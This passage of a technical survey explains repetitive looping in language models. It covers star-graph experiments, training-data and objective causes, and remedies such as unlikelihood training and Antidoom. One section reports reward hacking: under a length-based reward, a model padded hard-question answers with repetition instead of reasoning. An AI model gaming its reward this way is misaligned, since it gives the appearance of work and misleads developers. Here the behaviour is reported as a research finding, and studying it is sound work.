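To test this mechanism, Pipis and colleagues used a task in which they controlled the training distribution and knew which step was hard. In their star graph, a start node leads to a junction with five branches. Each branch is a chain of nodes, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The network receives a list of all the connections, followed by the start and the goal, then writes a walk one node at a time. At each node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

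Jumping back is easy because the network only has to copy the name of the start node. Most forward steps are also easy, since a node within a branch has one outgoing connection, which the network can look up in the list. The hard step is at the junction, where the network must trace the right branch backwards from the goal before it can write the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose 2024 star-graph task this one is based on, found that transformers learn the easy look-ups early and then choose a branch no better than chance. Later theory suggests that the remaining problem is as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers believe that the usual training methods, which adjust a network in small steps, cannot learn parity efficiently.

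The main network had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, and it trained on two million walks. It was large enough to represent the correct solution, so any failure at the junction came from the training process. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. The trained network instead moved back and forth between the start and the junction, as the proposition predicts. After a while, it usually picked a branch roughly at random and followed it to the end.

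A real network can condition on the whole walk, so it may behave differently from a learner without memory. In the table above, a learner without memory would return to the start about nine times at a temperature of 0.2 before entering a branch. The trained network averaged about six returns.

In that version of the task, the training walks never entered a wrong branch, so the network did not learn how to recover from one. As a result, a higher temperature shortened the loops without improving accuracy. The researchers therefore made a second version with exploration. At the junction, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5, a wrong one with probability 0.2, and the jump back with probability 0.3. A walk that reached the end of a wrong branch returned to the start.

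A network that cannot tell the branches apart again gives each one a probability of $0.7/5=0.14$. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, whereas choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20%. The network did worse than chance because it often never entered a branch.

With exploration, accuracy rose with temperature, but the walks remained inefficient. At a temperature of 1, they were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. Sampling at that temperature leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, so the network chooses the correct branch with a probability of about 0.14 instead of 0.5. A network without memory would therefore need about 3.6 times as many visits to the junction. The measured ratio is lower, perhaps because the trained network can use the record of branches that have already failed.

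When the researchers shortened the branches, the same 12-layer network learned the decision at the junction and reached the goal almost every time, without looping under greedy decoding. The training walks still jumped back 30% of the time. This network therefore looped only when the forward step was also hard to learn, so easy backward steps alone were not enough to cause looping.

### When the network is too small

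A network can also fail because it has too little capacity. Pipis and colleagues tested this by training three networks of different sizes on the shorter graph, using a larger set of node labels to make the task harder. The last column gives the average probability of jumping back from the junction in greedy walks, with each walk weighted equally. The correct value is 0.3.

| Layers | Parameters | Average greedy returns to the start | Probability of jumping back |
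|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 53.0 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.4 | 0.356 |
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | 0.286 |

The one-layer network reached the goal in 5.55% of greedy walks. The two-layer network did better than chance, with an accuracy of 28% to 35% depending on the temperature. All three networks trained on the same kind of data and were meant to differ only in size. Comparing them therefore gives better evidence for an effect of size than comparing open models, whose training often differs in other ways.

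The last column also shows that the two smaller networks gave the easy step too much probability, whereas the proposition predicts that this step keeps its correct probability while the hard step's share is split up. The 12-layer network did the same early in its training on the longer graph, when its average probability of jumping back was 0.372 without exploration and 0.430 with it. The researchers suggest that networks learn common, simple patterns first, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Both effects favour the backward step, so a small model may loop even where few alternatives compete with the right step.

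### Small errors that come back

The other mechanism does not require a hard step or a large error. In another version of the task, each training walk follows one of the five branches, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal is not there, the walk returns to the start and the choice is repeated with the same probabilities. An ideal learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the junction.

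A trained network gets these probabilities slightly wrong. Suppose it gives one branch 0.22 and the others a little less than 0.2. This error hardly matters when the network samples, but under greedy decoding it determines which branch the network takes. If the errors varied independently between visits, the network would in effect try branches at random and find the goal after five attempts on average, but if the errors stay the same, it takes the same wrong branch every time.

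Pipis and colleagues call these temporally correlated errors. They compared how the network ranked the branches on consecutive visits to the junction. The top-ranked branch was the same in about 80% of cases and the second-ranked branch in about 60%, compared with 20% for independent errors. Copying the branch it has just taken could explain why the network keeps the same first choice, but not why it often keeps the same second choice, which greedy decoding does not take. Much of the ranking seems to come from the parts of the input that stay the same, such as the list of connections and the goal.

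"Error" is slightly misleading. A perfect learner would give all five branches equal probabilities, so it would also loop if the program always broke ties the same way. The training data is part of the cause, since nothing in it makes the network less likely to choose a failed branch again.

The researchers tested this by changing the training walks. The first choice at the junction was still random, but on later visits each branch already tried lost a fixed amount of probability, which went to the untried branches. With a reduction of 0.1, a branch visited once fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and each of the other four rose to 0.225. The network trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never entered the same branch twice, because a moderate preference for untried branches was enough to outweigh the small errors.

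This result looks stronger after the October 2026 correction, which fixed a mistake involving padding, the filler tokens that make training sequences the same length. The table compares an earlier version of the paper with the corrected one.

| Measurement | Earlier version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Same first choice on consecutive visits | 96.7% | About 80% |
| Same second choice on consecutive visits | 76.7% | About 60% |
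| Walk length relative to a perfect learner, hard junction, temperature 1 | About 4 times | 2.74 times |
| Greedy loops after training that favours untried branches | Reduced | None at a reduction of 0.1 |

Both mechanisms remain after the correction, but the errors are less persistent than they first appeared. The earlier paper also suggested that the network kept favouring visited branches even when training steered it away from them. In the corrected results, this preference is no longer strong enough to cause greedy loops.

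The mechanisms can also work together. In another experiment, the junction had ten branches. The training walks took the correct branch half of the time and each of four wrong branches 12.5% of the time, so a perfect learner under greedy decoding would go straight to the goal. The trained network visited its most frequent branch an average of 16.9 times and reached the goal in only 15% of greedy walks. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal in 79.8% of walks.

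The researchers propose that the network repeats a mistake because it can recognise the branch it has already tried but cannot distinguish between the others. At first it cannot tell which branch is correct. After it has tried a wrong branch, it can identify that one from the walk, and its correct probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The failed branch is now the most probable single option, so greedy decoding chooses it again.

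### Two failed solutions and their teacher

Pipis and colleagues looked for these patterns in a real model by examining two AIME solutions from OpenThinker3-1.5B. In the problem about two-letter words, the model kept restating the rule for forming a word. To make progress, it had to deduce that no two letters from H to L can form a pair, because such a word would start with H or a later letter and so come after any word containing G. Deducing this takes some insight, unlike restating the rule.

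The researchers cut the solution off just as its final loop began and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped. The teacher's five continuations consisted of only two distinct texts, and neither looped. One reached the correct answer, and the other made good progress but missed a case.

Greedy continuations show only which option ranks first. To estimate how often each model would make progress, the researchers also sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each. They gave GPT-5 a list of key insights and asked it whether each continuation contained at least one. They ran similar tests at two points in the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, where GPT-5 judged whether the model corrected its mistake or went ahead with the count.

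| Starting point | Temperature | Student makes progress | Teacher makes progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter words, start of the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, start of the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

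At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher was 34 times as likely as the student to make progress on the two-letter words, as the hard-step mechanism predicts. Both models started from the same text, so the teacher's advantage did not come from a better start. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the student's successes from one to eight, still far below the teacher's 32.

The divisibility problem illustrates repeated mistakes. The student correctly found that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. This would make the last digit zero, a contradiction the student reached repeatedly. In the graph task, this corresponds to repeatedly following the same wrong branch to its end.

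The teacher's greedy continuations from the first contradiction all corrected the mistake, but the student's repeated it two or three more times before correcting it, and then got stuck in a later calculation. The teacher strongly favoured the right correction, whereas in the graph experiment with random branches, no branch was better than the others in the training data, so small errors could decide the outcome. The researchers therefore see this loop as closer to the ten-branch experiment, in which a hard decision and persistent errors combine.

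### Loops that fit less well

A hard step does not easily explain the final loop in the divisibility problem. The student had already found all three sets of three digits that add up to 17. It only had to note that there were three and move on to the next case, but it kept rechecking them. The teacher also looped from this point under greedy decoding, although its sampled continuations usually made progress.

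Pipis and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have learning errors too, or that the student's confused text may have misled it. Either could be true, but both explanations weaken the original contrast between a student that loops and a teacher that does not. If the text misled the teacher, it may also have caused some of the student's later loops, even when the next step was easy.

Loops that begin after the answer, as in the Phi-4 reasoning models, fit this explanation even less well, because ending the response should then be an easy step. Perhaps the models did not learn to end responses reliably, but nobody has shown this. Loops in high-precision arithmetic are also hard to explain this way, because a model can start repeating digits while it is still calculating correctly.

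The graph task also simplifies language by making each step one token, whereas a step in a proof is a phrase or a sentence. This could affect the central calculation. The researchers reply that the probability of a phrase is the product of its token probabilities, so the proposition applies to whole phrases as well. This is true of training, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suppose that five candidate steps all begin with "So" and the restatement begins with "Wait". If "So" has a probability of 0.7, greedy decoding chooses it, and the model commits to moving on before it has to pick one of the five steps. Hard steps therefore lose to easy ones under greedy decoding only if the candidates already differ at the token where they part from the restatement. Measuring the probabilities of the opening words at real looping points would show how often they do.

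The prefix test has other limits. The researchers chose prefixes where the student was known to loop, which favours the teacher, and three points in two solutions are too few to show how common the pattern is. GPT-5's judgements may also contain errors, although these would have to be very large to explain a gap of 1 against 34. The teacher also did not write these texts. Its probabilities show how a stronger model would continue them, which may differ from anything in the student's training data.

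The researchers acknowledge most of these gaps between the graph and real models. They designed the task to isolate simple mechanisms and do not claim that every loop matches one of them. In a real solution, different wordings can express the same step, so it is hard to list all the options and measure their probabilities. Several causes can also act at once.

Another objection is that some looping models had no teacher, since developers can train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues reply that this training resembles distillation from a better version of the same model, because the model in effect learns from its own best attempt out of $k$, which can contain steps that are hard for the model to reproduce. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had extra reinforcement learning and looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning,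 which shows only that a small amount of such training did not remove the loops.

### What other researchers found in 2026

No other group appears to have repeated the star-graph experiments or the prefix test, but some of the results from open models have independent support, such as the fall in reasoning loops with model size in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. The theory in that paper also describes what a model should do after a failure. Let $P_0(a\mid h)$ be the original probability of taking step $a$ after the partial solution $h$, and let $n_t(h,a)$ be the number of times the model has marked that step as wrong. If each mark is correct with probability $r$, the best update is

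$$P_t(a\mid h)\propto P_0(a\mid h)\,e^{-\eta\,n_t(h,a)},\qquad \eta=\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If the marks are right 80% of the time, each one divides the odds of the step by four. A wrong step's probability then falls from 60% to 27% after one mark and 9% after two. A model with persistent errors does not lower the step's probability as it should, and the ten-branch network even raises it above the alternatives. The training walks that favoured untried branches taught a simple form of the correct update.

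The theory suggests that a model may also repeat mistakes because it attributes a failure to the wrong step. If it detects errors only in the second half of a solution with $n$ steps, it may need more than $2^{n/2}$ failed attempts before it becomes less likely to repeat a wrong first step. For a 20-step solution, that is more than 1,024 attempts. The divisibility solution looks somewhat like this. The model detected the impossible last digit at the end, but the mistake was in an earlier equation, which it reused after each restart. Better error detection would help in such a case even if the model's probabilities for the next step stayed the same.

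Duan and colleagues offer a rival account, in which reasoning reaches an impasse and attention to recent text then sustains the loop. For repeated sentences, the two accounts are similar, because a model that gives every useful step too little probability has also reached an impasse. They differ on what would help. If hard steps are the cause, teaching a model those steps should reduce its loops even if its attention pattern stays the same. Duan and colleagues' account better explains repeated digits, because those loops do not require a difficult decision.

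The most serious complication is that on-policy distillation, a method meant to bring students closer to their teachers, can increase repetition. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal. This should correct errors in the situations the student actually encounters. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of repetitive outputs rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during such training on mathematics problems. One output repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

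The student was producing text on which the teacher's predictions were close to its own. As the researchers added copies of the same phrase to a passage, the two models' predictions converged, and after 16 copies the measured difference between them was 63 times smaller. They also cut off looping outputs 200 tokens into the loop and had the teacher continue with greedy decoding, and it kept looping in 93% of cases. In the problem about two-letter words, by contrast, QwQ-32B escaped the loop when it took over just as the final loop began. The models and tasks differ, but the results suggest that a teacher does better than its student mostly before the repetition or at its very start.

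This shows that a small average difference between student and teacher is a poor measure of whether the student will loop, because loops themselves can bring the average down. The original inference still holds, since a student that matched its teacher after every possible text could not loop more often than the teacher. The positions of the remaining differences matter more than their average size. Yu and colleagues tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose average accuracy over eight attempts was 6.87% after ordinary on-policy distillation. Training on only the 60% of positions where student and teacher agreed most gave 7.18%, while training on the 20% where they differed most gave 14.58%.

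The researchers also found that the student gave a median probability of about 0.0002 to tokens that the teacher favoured and the student rarely chose. The student would therefore almost never sample these tokens and learn from the teacher's feedback on them. Training the student directly on such tokens raised its accuracy to 18.32%. The full method, which also reduced the probability of tokens to which the teacher gave very low probability, achieved 20.20% and cut the average response from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens. These results support the broader claim that students give too little probability to useful continuations, although the experiment did not test whether the missing tokens were the hard steps of an argument.

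Developers do not seem to expect model size alone to solve the problem. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. All six went through the same extra training stage to reduce looping, which used examples from each model's own looping outputs.

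## What training data and training objectives contribute

Learning errors explain how a model can loop more often than its training text does, but not why that text contains so many easy backward steps or why training fails to correct a model that overuses them. Researchers have blamed repetition in the training data, the likelihood objective, and later training that makes certain words too probable. Reinforcement learning can also produce repetition when the reward favours longer outputs.

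### Repetition in the training text

The simplest explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, using five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers, and scientific papers. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one in the same text. They sorted each collection by this measure, split it into six parts of equal word count, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each. In every collection, more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output under greedy decoding. The output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text.

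Most of the repetition in the training text was part of ordinary good writing. For example, a sentence in one Wikipedia article repeats three two-word sequences to compare the uniforms of two ranks: major generals "wore two rows of nine buttons" and brigadier generals "wore two rows of eight buttons".

Because the sorted parts may have differed in subject and style as well as in repetition, Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on whole collections. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, at a rate of 60%, so that the model could not rely on an earlier copy to predict what came next. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the repetition in greedy continuations of 128 tokens.

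| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated phrases worked far better than hiding random words. The text was the same in each case, so hiding the repeated phrases mainly removed training in copying from earlier text. This fits the evidence that attention heads that copy also help sustain loops.

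This came with worse predictions of real text. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 in the control. To find out why, Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, a quarter related to the article's subject, and a quarter arose because English has few ways to say certain things, such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, only the subject-related repeats became noticeably less probable. Copying helps a model predict the names and terms that an article keeps using, so likelihood training encourages it.

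The same pattern appeared in instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a repetition score of 47.8% before instruction tuning and 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of requests and responses with a score of 5.5%. Adding examples built from Wikipedia raised the training data's score to 9.7% and the output's to 41.6%. The mixture also changed the kind of writing the model learned, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole increase. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

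Training data can explain why reasoning models loop more than instruction-tuned models. Pipis and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B looped very little, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. This was true even though the threshold for counting a loop was only 10 copies for instruction-tuned models, instead of 20. Reasoning traces contain much more restatement and backtracking than ordinary responses, so a model trained on them has more easy steps back to earlier points to learn.

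But the two OpenThinker3 models learned from the same teacher's traces, and the smaller one looped far more often than the larger one, while the teacher rarely looped. Repetition in the data also cannot explain why OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard problems than on easy ones, since the model and its training data were the same in both cases. The training text teaches the model to restate, but something else, perhaps the difficulty of the next step, determines when it gets stuck restating. Training data can also teach a model to avoid repetition, as the star-graph walks that favoured untried branches did.

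A model that never trained on another model's traces would provide a cleaner test of whether such traces cause looping. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without earlier exposure to reasoning traces. Its developers also tried to keep AI-written text out of the pre-training data. If such a model looped as often as distilled models of similar ability, traces from other models could not be the main cause of looping.

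### Training on text the model did not write

Another proposed cause is the likelihood objective, which trains a model to predict the next token of text that a person or a teacher model wrote. When the model generates, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to do. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. An early mistake may produce text unlike the training data, which leads the model to make more mistakes.

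A simple worst case shows why length matters. Suppose that each token has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being a mistake from which the model never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ of an output with $T$ tokens spoils the remaining $T-t$ tokens. As long as $\varepsilon T$ is small, the expected number of spoiled tokens is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

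If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an output of 200 tokens loses 0.02 tokens on average, and an output of 30,000 tokens loses about 450. The longer output is 150 times as long but loses more than 20,000 times as many tokens.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, doubted that this quadratic growth mattered much for language models, because most tasks at the time called for short texts. Reasoning models write long texts, so that reason does not apply to them. The assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake is also less realistic for them, because they learn from their training traces to notice mistakes and go back.

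Chiang and Chen looked for exposure bias in GPT-2 by having it continue the first 50 tokens of web documents. Greedy decoding ended in a loop about 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every sampling method they tried. They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the text before a loop should already contain mistakes, and those mistakes should put the model into internal states that real text does not produce.

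To test the first prediction, they compared 50 generated passages with the real continuations, stopping just before the repeated part first appeared. They could tell which passage was generated in 78% of cases, against 50% by guessing. The generated passages were often less informative or less relevant to the opening. RoBERTa, a separate language model, also assigned lower probability to the generated text than to real text, especially right after the opening.

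To test the second prediction, they counted how many internal states from real text lay within a fixed distance of GPT-2's internal states. Under greedy decoding, the count fell quickly as the output grew, and it dropped below the count for real continuations about ten tokens before the repetition began. Under sampling, it fell only slightly. This result is less secure because the measure worked only with the largest distance they tried.

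Both predictions held, and Chiang and Chen concluded that exposure bias is probably a partial cause. Their tests could have ruled out exposure bias but could not establish it. Greedy text differs from human text even without any learning error, because people do not always choose the most probable word, so the unusual internal states could come from the decoding rule. Exposure bias also does not easily explain why the model almost never looped when sampling, since it was still continuing its own text and its random choices introduced plenty of mistakes.

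Other studies disagree about whether exposure bias matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that removing the mismatch improved performance only slightly, and that the gap did not widen after longer passages of the model's own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a definition from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert, and found that errors do accumulate. Neither study concerned reasoning models. The most relevant evidence for those comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that repetition rose during on-policy distillation even though the student was training on its own outputs. Training a model on its own text is evidently not enough to prevent repetition if the training signal does not penalize it.

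### Punishing repeats directly

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, also criticized the likelihood objective because it depends little on which token ranks first. Suppose the correct token's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.31. The training loss rises by 0.12, whether or not another token now ranks higher. If a repeated token has a probability of 0.33, it now outranks the correct one, and greedy decoding will select it instead.

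Their remedy adds a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. At step $t$, the loss is

$$L_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared, except the correct one. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=1$, an earlier token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.9. The penalty is thus small for tokens that the model was unlikely to repeat anyway.

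This version still trains the model only on human text. In a second version, the model continued a 50-word opening by 100 words, and the loss penalised each word in a repeated sequence. The researchers fine-tuned models this way for 1,500 updates, mixed with ordinary training. They then had the models continue Wikipedia articles and measured the share of four-word sequences that were duplicates.

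| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The penalty on the model's own text reduced repetition more than the penalty on human text did, and perplexity barely changed. Two models can therefore predict real text equally well and still differ greatly in how much they repeat, which is good evidence that the likelihood objective does not constrain repetition tightly enough. In comparisons of beam-search outputs, readers preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary one 82% of the time.

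Li and colleagues consider it superficial to blame the likelihood objective for repetition. Their own model was also trained by likelihood, but it could not see many of the repeated phrases and repeated itself little. They argue that methods like that of Welleck and colleagues succeed by keeping a model from learning to repeat. As support, they applied ScaleGrad, a related method that favours words not yet used, only to the 19% of training words that were repetitions. Repetition in the output was 17.5%, compared with 12.5% for the full method and 47.1% for ordinary training. Applying the method to an equal number of randomly chosen words still reduced repetition to 23.0%. Targeting repeated words therefore works better than targeting random ones, but much of the benefit does not depend on it.

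The two positions are compatible because a model's tendency to repeat depends on both its training text and its objective, so changing either one can reduce it. Likelihood training does not reward extra repetition, since its loss is lowest when the model matches the training text exactly. But it gives no special weight to errors that greedy decoding turns into loops.

These experiments belong to the period of short continuations. Penalising every token that has already appeared would be a poor fit for a long calculation, which has to reuse its numbers and symbols. Developers of reasoning models now use negative examples more selectively. For its LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking model, Liquid AI reported the loop rate after each stage of training:

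| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, a late phase of pre-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good examples | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Training on good examples alone hardly changed the looping rate. For preference training, the company had the model write six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and a language model scored them. The best response became the preferred example, and if any response looped, it became the rejected one, whatever its score. During early reinforcement learning, the company also penalised repeated phrases. The rate fell most, in percentage points, when the company first used looping responses as negative examples, though each stage changed several things at once.

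### Overused words and the first repeated token

In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, a method that penalises only the token at which a loop starts. The company attributes loops to overtrained tokens, reinforcement from the context, and low-temperature decoding. The claim about overtrained tokens is new. Training can make some words too probable in general, for example when the training text includes a lot of AI-written material. In reasoning models, words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" often introduce a useful check or a new approach. A model that is uncertain how to continue may fall back on these words and repeatedly restart the same line of reasoning.

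The method works as follows:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program finds the loops and marks the first token of the first repeat, the point where the model began to copy instead of continuing.
3. At that position, the program collects the model's own most probable alternatives, removes very short tokens and symbols, and keeps up to 20.
4. Each training example consists of the text up to that point, the rejected token, and the group of preferred alternatives.
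5. The program limits how often any one token appears in the examples, because suppressing "Wait" or "So" too strongly harms the model's reasoning.

The last step is a form of preference training called Final Token Preference Optimization. The usual method, direct preference optimization, compares two whole responses. Liquid AI's version changes the scores of the rejected token and its alternatives at one position and keeps all other tokens close to their original scores. It raises the scores of several alternatives at once, since raising only one could create another overused token.

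The loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on the early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B. Benchmark scores rose for both models, most at low temperatures. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to fewer loops, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. Before the training, higher temperatures had improved the LFM checkpoint's scores. Afterwards, both models did better at low temperatures and lost accuracy near temperature 1. For these models, the earlier benefit of a high temperature seems to have come mostly from avoiding loops.

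### Whether the remedy reveals the cause

These results show that the choice at the first repeated token matters and that the models often had usable alternatives there, since the preferred tokens came from their own predictions and the scores improved. They provide less evidence about why the repeated token had ranked first.

Liquid AI's evidence for overtrained tokens is a count of the tokens that most often began a loop. "The" began 11.4% of loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2%, "Wait" 2.6% and "But" 2.5%. However, "The" is the most common word in English and would rank high in a count at almost any set of positions. To show that a token causes more than its share of loops, the company would have to compare its frequency at the start of loops with its frequency elsewhere in the same model's reasoning, and it does not give that comparison.

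Antidoom would also work if hard steps caused the repetition. When a model cannot distinguish between several candidate next steps, an easy restatement can rank above each of them. Lowering the restatement's probability and raising those of the candidates as a group would put one candidate first, and greedy decoding would select it. This would work even if the restatement had not been overtrained. The model would still be unable to identify the right candidate, but it could try one, which may be enough to reach an answer on problems within its ability.

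After one round of Antidoom training, other tokens began to trigger loops at other places, so Liquid AI recommends repeating the procedure. Training for too long often created new loops. If a few overused words were the whole problem, reducing their probability should have ended the loops. The new loops suggest that the model still reached points where no continuation was clearly better, and then repeated itself with a different opening word. There is therefore strong evidence that Antidoom is a practical remedy, but its results only weakly support the idea that overtrained tokens are the main cause.

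### What reinforcement learning changes

In the closest comparison, additional reinforcement learning did not reduce looping, even though it rewards whole responses instead of single tokens and avoids exposure bias in the strict sense by training the model on its own outputs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is Phi-4-reasoning with some additional reinforcement learning, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning on AIME problems. Its rate was one to three percentage points higher under each of the five definitions of a loop that Pipis and colleagues tried for these models, but with 60 problems, that difference is well within the noise.

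The usual training procedure may help explain the result. Developers generate the training outputs by sampling, often at a temperature of 1, where loops are rare. A loop that appears mainly under greedy decoding would seldom occur during training, so the reward would seldom penalize it. Training can also fail to penalize loops when it compares outputs within a group, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens most on hard problems, where most models also loop most.

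A token cap discourages long outputs to some extent. A response that reaches the cap usually contains no answer and receives no reward, so it scores below any successful attempt in its group. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on traces from a larger reasoning model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. The share of responses over the limit eventually levelled off, which suggests that the lost rewards had begun to hold the length down, but only after accuracy had fallen.

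### Repetition as a way to earn reward

To stabilise response length, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on it. Correct answers received a higher reward if they were short, while wrong answers received a smaller penalty if they were long, to encourage the model to keep thinking about problems it had not solved. The reward followed a smooth cosine curve between the shortest and longest responses. Responses that reached the length limit received a separate penalty.

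This made training more stable and improved accuracy, but with enough training the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of working towards a solution. The word "alternatively", which the researchers used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The model had an incentive to repeat itself because adding text could reduce its loss even when it could not solve a problem, and repeated text is the easiest kind to produce.

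The researchers countered this with a penalty for repeated phrases. It worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens themselves, because deducting it from the reward for the whole response also lowers the probability of the useful steps.

This is the clearest case in which a training objective produced repetition, because rewarding length encouraged padding. It does not explain loops in models that were never rewarded for length, such as the OpenThinker3 students. It also shows that a developer who wants more reasoning on hard problems has to check what the additional text contains.

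### Longer answers to easy questions

Training can also lengthen responses to questions that a model already answers correctly. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected questions whose sampled responses were all correct at the start of training. Such questions have no direct influence on the model under the reinforcement learning method they used, because every response receives the same reward. Yet responses to these questions grew longer during both reinforcement learning and supervised training on reasoning traces. Responses to test questions also grew longer.

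Words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent at the same time, on both easy and hard questions but more so on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns these words from hard problems, where they help, and then overuses them on easy problems because the same parameters handle both. This gives some support to Liquid AI's claim about overused words and suggests a source other than AI-written training text. However, the evidence is a correlation. Longer responses contain more places for a "wait", and the researchers did not show that adding the word by itself makes an easy answer longer.

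Their remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, shortens only unusually long responses to questions the model has mastered. If all the responses in a group are correct, the program computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their lengths and sets a cut-off at

$$T=\mu+3\sigma.$$

Suppose 31 responses have 1,000 tokens each and one has 8,000. The cut-off is then about 4,900 tokens. The program cuts the long response there and checks it again. If the answer came later, the response now counts as wrong. Its reward relative to the group becomes about −5.6, while each of the others receives about +0.2, so training strongly discourages the long response. The program makes no cuts if any response in the group was already wrong, which protects long reasoning on harder problems.

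The cut affected only about 0.5% of responses, but the trained models generated far less text. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME at temperature 0.6 for models trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15,498 | 5,151 | 30.0% | 52.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13,088 | 4,903 | 55.1% | 62.6% |
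| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10,299 | 4,151 | 72.4% | 73.2% |

Truncation accounts for only part of the improvement. DeepScaleR-Preview, trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning without this method, used 9,430 tokens and reached 40.3%. A stricter training cap of about 4,000 tokens reduced the largest model's accuracy to 65.3%, so some of its long reasoning had been useful.

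These figures measure length, and a shorter average could come from fewer loops, fewer needless checks or both. As a side effect, the truncation also made the model's choices at words such as "wait" almost certain, which reduced exploration, and the researchers had to add a separate constraint to slow this down. This could matter for looping, because a model with such concentrated next-token probabilities behaves much as it would at a lower temperature, where most reasoning models loop more.

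## Repetition when models describe video and transcribe pages

The best measurements of repetition in vision-language models come from two tasks, describing videos and transcribing scanned pages. Video descriptions can vary widely in content and length, while a scanned page determines nearly every word of its transcription. Published repetition rates are far higher for video, but much of the difference comes from a looser definition of repetition for that task.

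### Ten models and 10,000 videos

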